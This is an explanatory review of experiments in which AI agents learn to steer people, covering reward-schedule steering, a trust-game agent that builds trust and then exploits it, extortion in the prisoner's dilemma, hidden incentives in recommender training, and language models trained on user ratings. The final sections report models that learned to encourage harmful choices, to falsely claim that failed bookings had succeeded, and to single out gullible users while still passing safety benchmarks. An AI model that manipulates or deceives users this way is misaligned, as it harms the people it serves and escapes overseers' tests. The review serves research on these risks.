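A person who prefers one of two equally rewarded squares does not necessarily lose anything. A competition that used the same task provides evidence on the losses. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to submit reward schedules under the same rule of 25 rewards per option. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the entry that produced the strongest bias, which they wrote by hand on the theory that people like regularity. It rewarded every second choice of the target, then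 every third, and so on up to every fifth, and it broke off the pattern whenever a person tried the other option.

The 262 people who faced this program picked the target 69.8% of the time. They collected about 25 rewards on average, the same as picking at random would earn. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly averaged 28, and the rest 24.6. People who faced the rival programs, which steered less strongly, averaged around 29 or 30. Stronger steering does seem to have cost people money, although every schedule in the competition was designed to steer people, so there was no unsteered group for comparison.

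Given what the handwritten program achieved, a trained agent evidently wasn't needed to get a bias the size of the 70% result. The two results come from different groups of people, so they can't be used to rank the methods. With training, though, nobody has to come up with the psychological theory first.

*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) fitted very small networks to people's behaviour in tasks of this kind, with and without an agent controlling the rewards. It classed 36% of people as resistant to steering. People's behaviour before any steering predicted how susceptible they would be, and the resistant ones started with almost no preference between the options. George and colleagues propose using such networks to audit systems that hand out rewards, by checking whether users' preferences drift outside the normal range. An operator could use the same measurements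 to find the users easiest to steer.

### Provoking mistakes

The second experiment is weaker evidence about shaping. On each of 350 trials, people had to press the space bar when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw another, which appeared 10% of the time. The agent chose the order of the shapes to cause as many mistakes as possible. It received no information about how each person was responding, so it could not adapt to them.

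The 139 people who saw the shapes in an order chosen by the agent made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The agent put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people are more likely to make mistakes. It couldn't put them all there, because a cluster of rare shapes would have kept people alert.

In a statement from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where he worked, Dezfouli called the research theoretical but its implications "potentially quite staggering". Two extra mistakes in 350 trials is a small effect, though the task gave the agent very little scope to influence people. The third experiment gave it more, and is the closest of the three to the games in earlier sections.

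### Two trustees with different rewards

The trust game has two players, an investor and a trustee, and lasts ten rounds. In each round the investor gets 20 units and can send any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much of the tripled sum to return. People played the investor and earned a cent per unit. The agent played the trustee and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

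Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people play with a trustee that repaid at random. People generally invested more after getting a larger share back. The researchers then fitted a network with only three recurrent units (according to the study's *Supplementary Information*) to this data and used it as the simulated investor for two agents. They rewarded the first, MAX, for the units it kept in each round. The second, FAIR, got no reward until the end of the game, when it lost a point for every unit of difference between the two players' totals.

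MAX played against 209 people. It made high repayments at first, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. When a person invested little early on, it sometimes returned as much as 75% to encourage larger investments. It earned significantly more than FAIR or the trustee that repaid at random. M-FOS had shown the same pattern against naive learners.

A trustee that repays at random is easy to beat, because it gives back half of the tripled sum on average. A trustee that was always stingy might also have beaten it, but Dezfouli and colleagues didn't test one. The experiment therefore shows that MAX learned to build trust and then use it up, but not how much this earned compared with constant stinginess.

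FAIR played against 155 people and repaid more, and they invested more as the game went on. The gap between the players' earnings was significantly smaller than with MAX or with random repayment. The table shows the repayment needed to equalize earnings in a single round.

| Investor sends | Trustee receives | Share returned for equality | Each player ends the round with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | none | 15 |
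| 10 | 30 | one third | 20 |
| 20 | 60 | one half | 30 |

If the investor sends less than 5 units, they come out ahead even if the trustee keeps everything, so FAIR had to get investments above that level. All three rows would give FAIR the same reward, although the players earn twice as much in the last row as in the first. FAIR's reward depended only on the gap between the players' earnings, not on the investor's total earnings. Higher investments were useful to FAIR because they left more room to close that gap. As in the ShapeLLM experiments, changing the reward changed how the co-player fared.

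### The Good Shepherd: paying the agent in other people's earnings

Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind rewarded their agent only for the participants' earnings. In their public-goods game, each of four participants has an endowment and decides what fraction to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the agent decides how to divide it among the four.

If the agent divides the pool equally, a participant who puts in one coin gets 0.4 back and so loses 0.6, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. Each participant is then tempted to hold back and live off the others' contributions. A better payout rule can remove this temptation. Because the agent pays out the whole pool, the group's total earnings are always

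total earnings = total endowments + 0.6 × total contributions

so the agent can raise its reward only by getting people to contribute more.

In the inner loop, four naive learners start with random contribution levels and play ten games under a fixed payout rule, adjusting their contributions after each game. The outer loop then adjusts the rule to raise the learners' average earnings over the ten games, and the inner loop restarts with new learners. Balaguer and colleagues made 5,000 such adjustments to the rule.

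Unlike the networks of Dezfouli and colleagues, these simulated participants had learned nothing from human data.

The payout rule also stays the same throughout the inner loop, whereas M-FOS could change its policy from one game to the next. This rules out winning people's trust under one rule and exploiting it under another. A participant can always keep the whole endowment by contributing nothing, so one who adapts fully to a fixed rule cannot end up with less.

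Balaguer and colleagues also used the method to train selfish agents, rewarded for their own score, in 12 two-player games. In 11 of them the agent did as well as the best alternative strategy, and in the prisoner's dilemma it clearly beat all the alternatives, including tit-for-tat and LOLA. They plotted only the agent's score, so it is unclear whether the agent taught its co-players to cooperate faster than tit-for-tat did or took a larger share from them. The results for M-FOS make the second explanation at least likely.

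The researchers then tested the trained payout rule on 236 groups of four people, with endowments of 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Each group played ten rounds with an equal split, then ten rounds under each of two other rules. People earned real money in proportion to their results. Average earnings were higher under the trained rule than under equal division, random division, or either of two rules that paid people according to their contributions.

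Dropouts are a serious weakness of the test. When someone dropped out, a program took over and contributed at random. The researchers excluded the program's moves, 39% of all responses, from the analysis, but those moves had already affected the payouts of the people who stayed. Those who stayed would also be an unrepresentative group if people were more likely to leave under rules they disliked, and Balaguer and colleagues don't report dropouts for each rule. They say only that the rule could "withstand a basic transfer" to people.

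A reward based on average earnings also does not depend on how the earnings are divided. A rule that raised everyone's contributions by underpaying one participant could score as well as a fair one.

### How good a simulation has to be

The two studies simulated people in very different ways, and it matters which way works. If people behave enough like naive learners, results on naive learners should carry over to them.

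In the task with two squares, strategies learned against one kind of simulated learner don't work well against another. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an agent against Q-learners, simple programs that keep a running estimate of the reward from each option. This agent got Q-learners to pick the target 73.4% of the time, but got the network fitted to people to pick it only 58.1% of the time. The agent trained on that network got Q-learners to pick the target only 55.2% of the time. Dan and Loewenstein had earlier found a similar drop in simulations with a schedule that adapted to a Q-learner's choices. It got 70% target choices when they had designed it for Q-learners, and 52% when they had designed it for a different model of learning.

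In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) made the comparison with real people, using a public-goods game much like the one in *The Good Shepherd*. They trained two agents to divide the pool in ways that simulated players would vote for. One agent trained with networks that imitated people, and the other with players that learned to maximise their own return. When 736 people tried both agents' rules, 57.2% preferred those of the agent trained with imitated people.

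The difference came from games with unequal endowments. The agent trained on self-interested players paid mostly the three poorer participants, who made up a majority of the voters. The richest participant soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, including the poorer three. With equal endowments, the two agents did about equally well. Naive learners may therefore be good enough stand-ins for people when a game treats everyone alike, but less so when someone feels singled out.

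A network fitted to people learns from people whom nobody was steering. The agent may push it into situations that never came up in that data, where its predictions could be wrong. This is probably part of why the agent in the first experiment got 76.4% from simulated people and 70% from real ones, though the two groups of people also differed.

Later work suggests that more data can largely solve this. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a game in which a manager hands out resources from a shared pool and four players decide how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40%, and the game ends if the pool runs out. The researchers trained networks to imitate players, using data from several hundred games between people, then trained an agent to act as manager for these simulated players and maximise their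 total earnings. Real people then behaved almost exactly as the networks had predicted, even under a rule that was not in the networks' training data. Groups managed by the agent earned about 150% more than groups under the best of the simple rules it was compared with.

This agent learned a form of reciprocity. When players returned nothing, it cut them off, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back. Koster and colleagues compare this to forgiving versions of tit-for-tat.

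### Steering people without a simulator

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a fixed set of recordings of real people instead of simulated ones. The recordings showed pairs playing a cooperative cooking game. The training was offline, meaning that the agent learned from the recordings with no further interaction. It then played the game with ten new people.

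One version of the task gave double the reward if the human partner delivered the soup. The agent learned to put a plate down next to its partner and walk off, and the partner would pick it up and serve. Nobody in the recordings had done this on purpose, but training combined two behaviors that did appear in them: some people put down a plate they had picked up by mistake, and people tended to use a plate that was close by.

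In another version, soups made only of tomatoes were worth double. The agent stood between its partner and the onions until the partner seemed to be heading for the tomatoes, then went back to its own work. To check that the gain came from influence, Hong and colleagues paired the agent with a program that always picked up onions. With this partner, the agent did no better than agents trained by other methods.

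The agent and its partner shared a score here, so the influence helped both by that measure. Hong and colleagues warn that the same ability would do harm if the agent had the wrong objective, and they give recommender systems as an example. A study of ten people and one kitchen game is a small basis for general claims, but the method needed only about 20 to 25 recorded games for each training set. Chat systems that learn from their users' feedback have far more data.

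Two further studies used models of people for openly harmful ends. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, fitted a network to the decisions people made after seeing an AI's recommendation and explanation. They then changed the explanations but not the recommendations. In one task, people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers optimised the explanations to push them towards yes for men and no for women. The altered explanations made people's decisions significantly less fair across the study. When the researchers used the same networks with a benign target, people made better decisions in most tasks. In both cases, people generally noticed nothing odd about the explanations.

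Those decisions were independent of one another, so there was no learning to exploit. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) added learning. The researchers first modelled how people's trust rises and falls with an AI assistant's record, then had an assistant join 25 teams of three students in a trivia game. The assistant was rewarded for damaging the team, so it had to weigh the damage from each wrong answer against the trust it would lose. When it lied, it backed the team's most accurate member in a round where that member was wrong. It lowered the teams' scores, although people relied on it less as its mistakes added up.

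### What people agreed to

MAX and FAIR used the same learning algorithm and the same simulated investors, but people fared quite differently with them. The Good Shepherd went further by tying the agent's reward to people's earnings. People in both studies agreed to take part and were paid, but whatever the agent was rewarded for, nobody asked them whether they wanted it to influence their choices.

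By the definition used so far, MAX is a stronger case of manipulation than any of the shapers that met only programs. Training selected its early generosity because it earned MAX more, and people who still trusted MAX in the last round lost everything they invested in it. Unlike a naive learner, they could have refused if they had known what MAX was doing. FAIR and the Good Shepherd's payout rule did not harm people, at least on average, but they also influenced them without their consent.

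Other experiments gave people more control. The players in Koster and colleagues' voting experiments tried two payout rules and then chose which one to play under again. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on simulated groups to suggest which of 16 players should be linked. People could accept or reject each suggestion about their own links. By the last round, 77.7% of people in groups with the agent were cooperating, compared with 42.8% in groups whose links never changed.

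This kind of influence also seems to work when people are told its aim. In their later experiments with the shared pool, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues told players that the manager was trying to make all of them as much money as possible. Groups under this manager still earned more than groups under the simple rule used for comparison, and their earnings rose over three games in a row. Players nevertheless preferred a simpler rule that the researchers could explain to them in full, and rated it as fairer, although the most advanced agent earned them more in total.

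Dezfouli and colleagues did not run such a test with MAX. An investor who knew that MAX was playing only for its own gain could have kept all 20 units in every round.

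## How people respond to extortionate computer players

Shapers that practise on naive learners learn to extort them, but the same strategy would work on people only if people learn in a similar way. Several experiments have tested this by having people play the iterated prisoner's dilemma against fixed extortionate programs, which resemble the strategies that Meulemans and colleagues' shapers learned. Most people refused to cooperate fully, even though this lowered their own earnings. But in long games against an opponent they knew was a computer, they mostly gave in and cooperated.

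### Sixty rounds against a fixed program

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. In each round, both players earned 30 euro cents if they both cooperated and 10 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other earned nothing. The students did not know how long the game would last or that their co-player was a program.

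The strongly extortionate program never cooperated after a student had defected. After a student had cooperated, it cooperated 69% of the time if it had just cooperated too, and 54% of the time if it had just defected. The strongly generous program always cooperated after a student had cooperated and sometimes after a student had defected, including 36% of the time after mutual defection. The mild versions of both were closer to tit-for-tat.

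Both strong programs gave students the same financial reason to cooperate. For every extra cent that a student's cooperation earned the program, the student earned a third of a cent. A student who always cooperated with the strong extortioner would have earned about 19 cents a round, while the program would have earned 37. Full cooperation with a generous program would have earned each player 30 cents a round.

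The table shows average earnings per round in cents. The cooperation rates come from *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022), which reanalyzed the data.

| Program | Students' cooperation | Program's earnings | Students' earnings | Program's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 29.6% | 19.2 | 12.8 | +6.4 |
| Mild extortion | 39.5% | 20.8 | 16.5 | +4.3 |
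| Mild generosity | 64.8% | 23.5 | 26.0 | −2.5 |
| Strong generosity | 70.3% | 23.7 | 28.0 | −4.3 |

The extortioners beat every student they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners did. Students' cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Their cooperation with the extortioners rose from 30% to 40%, which could have been due to chance. By the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner had stopped cooperating altogether, and fewer than 14% were cooperating every time. The simulated co-players that Press and Dyson tested had all ended at full cooperation.

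Cutting cooperation by ten percentage points lowered a student's earnings by 1.1 cents a round and the strong extortioner's by 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the students' refusal to cooperate as punishment, and more than half of the students said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions.

The students did not need to work out the program's strategy to resist it. Across all four programs, they cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. Extortioners defect often, so a player who responds in kind will often refuse to cooperate with them.

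### A concern for fairness, or a bad habit

McAvoy and colleagues compare two ways of learning that might explain these results. In both, the learner occasionally considers a slightly altered version of its strategy. A selfish learner adopts the change if it raises its own payoff, as a naive learner would. A fairness-weighted learner has two aims, and picks one of them at random each time. With probability

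ω = exp(−(π₁ − π₂)² / 2σ²)

it adopts the change only if the change raises the two players' combined payoff. Otherwise it adopts the change only if it narrows the gap between their payoffs, π₁ and π₂. The number σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. With the payoffs from the first section and σ = 0.1, it aims for the higher total 61% of the time when the gap is 0.1 points, but only 1% of the time when the gap is 0.3.

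Against a generous program, full cooperation gives both the highest total and equal payoffs. Against an extortioner, a player can't get both, because the two sides earn the same only if both defect. In simulations, selfish learners came to cooperate with both strong programs, while learners that gave weight to fairness cooperated fully only with the generous one. The students behaved more like the learners that gave weight to fairness. They cooperated 31.3% of the time with each strong program in the first three rounds. In the last three, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program and 33.3% with the extortioner.

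Weighing fairness can also benefit the learner. In the simulations, only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended up cooperating, but most pairs did when one learner was fairness-weighted. That learner occasionally cooperates when both are defecting, because this raises their combined score, and it withholds cooperation when it falls behind. This teaches even a selfish co-player to cooperate. People who learn this way would therefore put some pressure on a shaper to cooperate.

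But a concern for fairness may not be needed to explain the data. *Dynamics of Human Cooperation in Economic Games* (Spanknebel and Pawelzik, 2015) reproduced much of the pattern with a simulated player that follows a simpler rule. After each move, the player becomes more likely to repeat that move in the same situation, in proportion to the reward it received. Cooperation rose from 47% to 76% with the strongly generous program and fell from 47% to 24% with the strong extortioner.

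These players get into the habit of defecting because mutual defection earns 10 cents a round, which reinforces defection. An extortioner never cooperates after a round of mutual defection, while the generous program does so about one time in three. The learning rule also predicted fairly well how individual students would play in the last ten rounds from their choices in the first ten. However, it reinforced cooperation three times as strongly as defection, and Spanknebel and Pawelzik acknowledge that this bias amounts to giving mutual cooperation extra value.

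The distinction matters for shaping because, if people are stuck in a habit of defecting, a shaper could get them out of it by starting generously, as M-FOS and MAX did, and then begin to extort them. If people instead object to unequal terms, they would resist again once the terms became unequal. McAvoy and colleagues' reanalysis can't show which explanation is right, because their selfish learner can calculate exactly whether a change would raise its long-run payoff, which a student with 60 rounds of experience cannot do.

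### Longer games and a co-player known to be a computer

A later experiment provides better evidence. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) used the same two strong programs with 256 students in China. Some played 60 rounds and others played 500. Half were told they would face a fixed computer program, and half only that they would face a fixed opponent.

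| What students knew | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Not told about the computer | Generous program earned more | Generous program earned more |
| Told about the computer | No significant difference | Extortioner earned more |

The payoffs were the same as before, with 10 cents counted as one point, so mutual cooperation earned 3 points per round. In the long games where students knew about the computer, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program 2.26. Half of the extortioners averaged more than 3. Students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. Based on the relation each program enforces between the two scores, students would have averaged about 1.65 points with the extortioner and 2.75 with the generous program.

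The strength of the extortion cannot explain why this result differs from the one in 2014, since both experiments used the same strong extortioner. Differences between the students probably don't explain it either, because the earlier finding was reproduced in short games where students weren't told about the computer. The remaining explanations are the length of the game and what students knew, and the result differed only when both changed. When students did not know about the computer, their cooperation with the extortioner declined over 500 rounds. When they knew but played only 60 rounds, they still cooperated more with the generous program, although the two programs' earnings were not significantly different. The gap in cooperation therefore disappears only in the long games, although McAvoy and colleagues say it disappears when people know they face a computer.

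Habit alone can't easily explain why students played differently when they knew their co-player was a computer. A player who only repeats rewarded moves would respond to the same program in the same way, whatever they had been told about it. Students' beliefs about their co-player evidently mattered, and Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to demand fairness from a machine.

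Alternatively, students who knew the program was fixed may have seen no point in punishing it, since refusing could not win them better terms. If that is why they gave in, people might resist an AI system more when they know it is learning from them. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it does show that telling people they are dealing with a machine is not enough to protect them, and that doing so made them easier to exploit in long games.

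### When people extort each other

In the experiments so far, the extortioner could not stop extorting. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) tested whether people would extort each other. In it, 51 pairs of students played 49 rounds with the payoffs from the 2014 study. In some pairs, one designated player could win an extra €10 by finishing at least 10% ahead. In others, either player could win it, and the remaining pairs had no bonus.

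Without the bonus, players cooperated in 55% of rounds and earned an average of 23.1 cents a round. In both groups with the bonus, cooperation fell to 35% and earnings to about 19 cents. Ten of the 18 designated players won the bonus. Co-players sometimes punished the players who extorted them, but the extorters did not become more willing to return cooperation later in the game. Becks and Milinski conclude that the extorters' persistence forced the co-players to give in.

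The co-players gave in only partly, since both players defected in almost half of all rounds. Extortion also earned less from the game itself than generous play did in the pairs without a bonus. It was profitable only because of the bonus, which was worth about 20 cents a round, more than players in those groups averaged from the game. The evidence that these players used extortion in the strict sense is weaker. The researchers looked for extortion among players who had finished at least 10% ahead, and they acknowledge that the play only approximated the theoretical strategy.

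The pairs without the bonus also give a baseline for what students in the 2014 experiment might have earned without a shaper. Students earned 23.1 cents with another student but only 12.8 with the strong extortioner, so this was the severe form of exploitation. With the generous programs, they earned more than the baseline. The comparison is only rough, because all pairs in the later experiment could earn a separate bonus for high joint earnings, which may have encouraged cooperation.

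People also extort each other without a bonus if resisting is too risky for their co-players. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) had one player play the prisoner's dilemma against two others at once. In one version, every ten rounds that player could replace one of the two with a third person, who had been sitting out and earning nothing. Thirteen of the 29 players with this power became extortioners, compared with one of 17 without it. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their co-players earned 16.1, while players who had the same power but did not extort earned 22.1. A few co-players tried to resist, but the extortioners usually replaced them soon after.

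*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that extortion can also depend on what co-players see. The study used a trust game in which both players move at once. The first player does best by cooperating if the second has more than a one-in-four chance of cooperating, while the second never loses by defecting. Players kept their roles but met someone new each round. Some first players saw only the second player's last move, and others saw how often the second player had cooperated in all earlier rounds.

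When only the last move was visible, none of the 27 second players averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. When their overall record was visible, 10 of 29 did so when choosing moves round by round, and 17 of 29 when setting a fixed cooperation rate in advance. A single visible defection usually led the next first player to defect, but a second player who had cooperated 75% of the time was still worth trusting. About a fifth of the first players were willing to cooperate with someone who had cooperated only 25% of the time.

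People can see that a co-player is taking more than a fair share and still accept it. First players in this game would probably not meet the same person in the next round, so refusing could do little to get them better terms. Detecting unfairness protects people only if they are also willing to give up some of their own payoff to punish it.

### What these responses would reward in training

None of these programs learned from the people they played, so any conclusion about training is an inference. Suppose a training process had tried the four programs from the 2014 study on the same students and kept the one with the highest reward. If the reward were total earnings, it would have kept the strongly generous program, which earned 23.7 cents a round. If the reward were the program's lead over the student, it would have kept the strong extortioner, which led by 6.4 cents. The two rewards rank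 all four programs in opposite order.

Theory also suggests that refusing to give in to extortion can push an agent towards fairness. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, identify strategies that do not give in, and show that a payoff-maximising extortioner does best by offering them an equal split. An agent trained to maximise its total payoff against people who punish extortion should therefore move away from it, but an agent rewarded for finishing ahead has no such reason, because punishment lowers its payoff more than its co-player's but still leaves it ahead.

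A reward based on total income isn't enough to discourage extortion when people don't resist. In Wang and colleagues' long games with a known computer, that reward would favour the extortioner by 30%. It would also favour extortion if people could not afford to punish the agent, or did not notice what it was doing, as in the experiments with covert steering. The same problem would arise if the agent trained on simulated people who never refuse unfair terms. Such an agent might do badly against people like the 2014 students, who would lose income too.

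A trained agent would also have more options than these four programs. The experiments did not include tit-for-tat, which might have earned more than the generous programs because it never forgives a defection. More worryingly, an agent that remembers how each person plays could earn the most by extorting those who give in and being generous only to those who refuse.

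## Systems rewarded by the users they influence

Researchers built most of the agents described so far to find out whether they would influence others. Recommender systems and chatbots train on people's responses, such as clicks, ratings and return visits, but their developers mostly want them to serve users rather than change them. Users change anyway, and a system that scores better with some kinds of user can gain by making other users more like them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how a system can learn to do this even when its own updates reward only immediate results.

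### How an outer loop reveals a hidden incentive

Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by making readers more predictable. It might narrow their interests, or drive away the readers whose clicks are hardest to predict. Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, because the program changes the mix of people and behaviour it will face later. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it predicts.

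Whether the recommender learns to change its readers depends on the training method, even if the score stays the same. If it updates after each click, using only that click, training doesn't reward it for an article's effect on the reader's later choices. Changing readers would still raise the score, but the training never leads the recommender to do it. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden.

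An outer loop can reveal an incentive to influence users. Suppose the site runs 20 versions of the recommender, each with its own readers, and regularly replaces the least accurate versions with copies of the most accurate. A version that happens to make its readers more predictable will score well later, so the site will copy it, even though none of its own updates rewarded it for changing readers. Unlike M-FOS's outer loop, which selected for influence on purpose, the news site's would do so by accident.

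### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

To isolate the effect, Krueger and colleagues built a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's current reward by half a point and raises its reward at the next step by a full point.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −0.5 | −1 |
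| **Cooperated last time** | 0.5 | 0 |

A program that always cooperates earns an average reward of 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But defecting earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step, and the program is trained to maximise only that step's reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because the program is giving up reward now to improve its own future situation, as a recommender would if it accepted less reward now in order to change its users.

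Programs with ordinary training almost never learned to cooperate, so they passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training (PBT), which trains many programs in parallel. At regular intervals, PBT replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the programs often failed the test, although neither the reward nor their own learning rule had changed.

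PBT compares programs by their reward on the last step of each interval. A program that has been cooperating gets 0 on that step and one that has been defecting gets −0.5, so PBT copies the cooperator, even though every update within a program pushes it towards defection. Large populations failed more often because they are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative program by chance. Short intervals also led to more failures because they give PBT more opportunities to copy such a program.

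The same thing happened in a prediction task. The program had to predict two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one made the other perfectly predictable on the next step. Programs given ordinary training guessed zero, while those trained with PBT in large populations often learned to guess above 0.5.

PBT sometimes produced cooperation even when it compared programs after every step, which is too soon to reward long-term results. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT also picks up a correlation between cooperation and high reward, which tends to arise because a program that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago. They tested this with Q-learning and no outer loop. A Q-learner that seldom changes its move mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, or cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, so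 cooperating can look about as good as defecting. In three of five runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Leaving out the outer loop therefore doesn't guarantee that the incentive stays hidden.

### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site has several types of reader and several types of article. When a reader arrives, the recommender chooses which type of article to show at the top, and the reader clicks on an article according to their interests. The reader's interest in the top article's topic then goes up, and readers of that type become more or less likely to visit again, depending on how much the top article interested them. The recommender is a small network that learns to predict the click.

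The researchers ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using 20 recommenders and a selection step after every ten updates. PBT made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed readers' interests faster and further, and shifted the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of reader.

Readers in this simulation change no matter what the recommender does, so the shift alone shows little. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, those trained with PBT had changed their audience more than the ordinary ones had if accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that part of their success came from the changed audience. Below 60%, they had changed it less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong recommenders pick up the incentive. If that holds for real systems, a company could find no sign of the problem in an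 early version and then encounter it in a later, stronger one.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another program inherits the benefit of its actions. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well on the simulated news site. It would also be harder to use on a real site, because it assumes that the copies don't affect each other, and readers in different groups talk to one another.

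A simpler remedy would be to penalise a system for any change in its users. Krueger and colleagues prefer to hide the incentive, because a system penalised for change would gain by keeping people as they are, even when a good argument would otherwise have changed their minds.

### Language models trained on simulated users' approval

The simulated readers followed two invented rules and could only click. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on conversations, using the kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies collect from users. Language models also played the users. The training repeats four steps:

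1. The current model talks with many simulated users.
2. A language model standing in for the user rates each of its replies.
3. The program picks out the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings.
4. An update makes the replies in the best conversations more likely and those in the worst less likely.

The update method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from separate examples of good and bad replies, so it doesn't need two answers to the same question. The researchers repeated the steps until the ratings stopped rising. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained Meta model, and used four kinds of conversation.

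| Conversation | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Strongly tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | Wants a booking, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see | Claim success, or cast doubt on the plan |
| Action advice | Unsure whether to do something risky, such as gambling | Leave out the risks, so that the user goes ahead |
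| Political questions | Asks for an opinion while hinting at their own | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The model behaved well at first, apart from some of its action advice. It learned the harmful behaviours within a few rounds of training, and they became more extreme with further training. When an organ-transplant patient was thinking of skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine, one trained model said that missing one wouldn't make much difference.

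This closely fits the definition of manipulation, because a user who believes in a booking that doesn't exist has not agreed to be misled. It is less clear whether the models planned any of it. When Williams and colleagues gave them a private scratchpad, some of the reasoning looked like deliberate strategy, but the most noticeable pattern was rationalization of whatever training had rewarded.

### Picking out the users who respond

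In therapy-style conversations, many people would rate an honest answer more highly than bad advice. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users into a "gameable" group, who approved of harmful encouragement, and a group who did not. Before each conversation, the model received notes on the user's history and character, which differed between the groups.

The model learned to encourage harm even when only 2% of users were gameable, and it behaved well with the rest. One illustration used two nearly identical profiles of a man who had been losing his temper with his staff and his wife. The model offered to help the man with independent traits explore the causes of his stress, but it told the gullible one that his family and staff were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

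The therapy-talk model learned from ratings alone to behave much as a shaper with a memory might, exploiting people who give in and treating the rest fairly. It didn't have to compromise between the two groups because it could tell from the notes which group a user was in. Resistance by most users therefore does little to protect the few who don't resist.

Removing the notes might not help much. In follow-up experiments where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues found signs of similar targeting when the groups' opening messages differed only subtly, and when the groups looked alike until the second exchange. The models had somewhat more trouble telling users apart in some of these versions.

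Paid raters are harder to target, because a model generally knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer. The model can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues cite a user study in which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found similar effects with real raters in lower-stakes tasks.

### Why standard tests missed it, and what the mitigations did

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two existing tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. The models often scored no worse than before training, and sometimes better. When 2% of users were gameable, the therapy-talk model's scores were indistinguishable from the original model's. General tests contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour, so a model that harms only a recognisable minority of users can pass them easily.

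The researchers then mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when that data made up three quarters of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk. But it improved the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on them would have believed the problem was shrinking.

Filtering worked somewhat better. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and vetoed the harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried a plain instruction to spot harm, a longer set of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best.

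In booking assistance, filtering changed how the model manipulated users. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking. When the ticket system failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass, the model dwelt on how tiring subtitles can be and suggested watching a short film or trailer first. It never told the user about the error. Its reply reads like considerate advice, so a filter that looks for harmful text will let it through.

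In therapy talk and political questions, the filter detected and removed most of the harmful conversations. The model still learned to produce such conversations consistently from the borderline cases that passed. A filter that can detect the problem in a finished model may therefore fail to prevent it during training.

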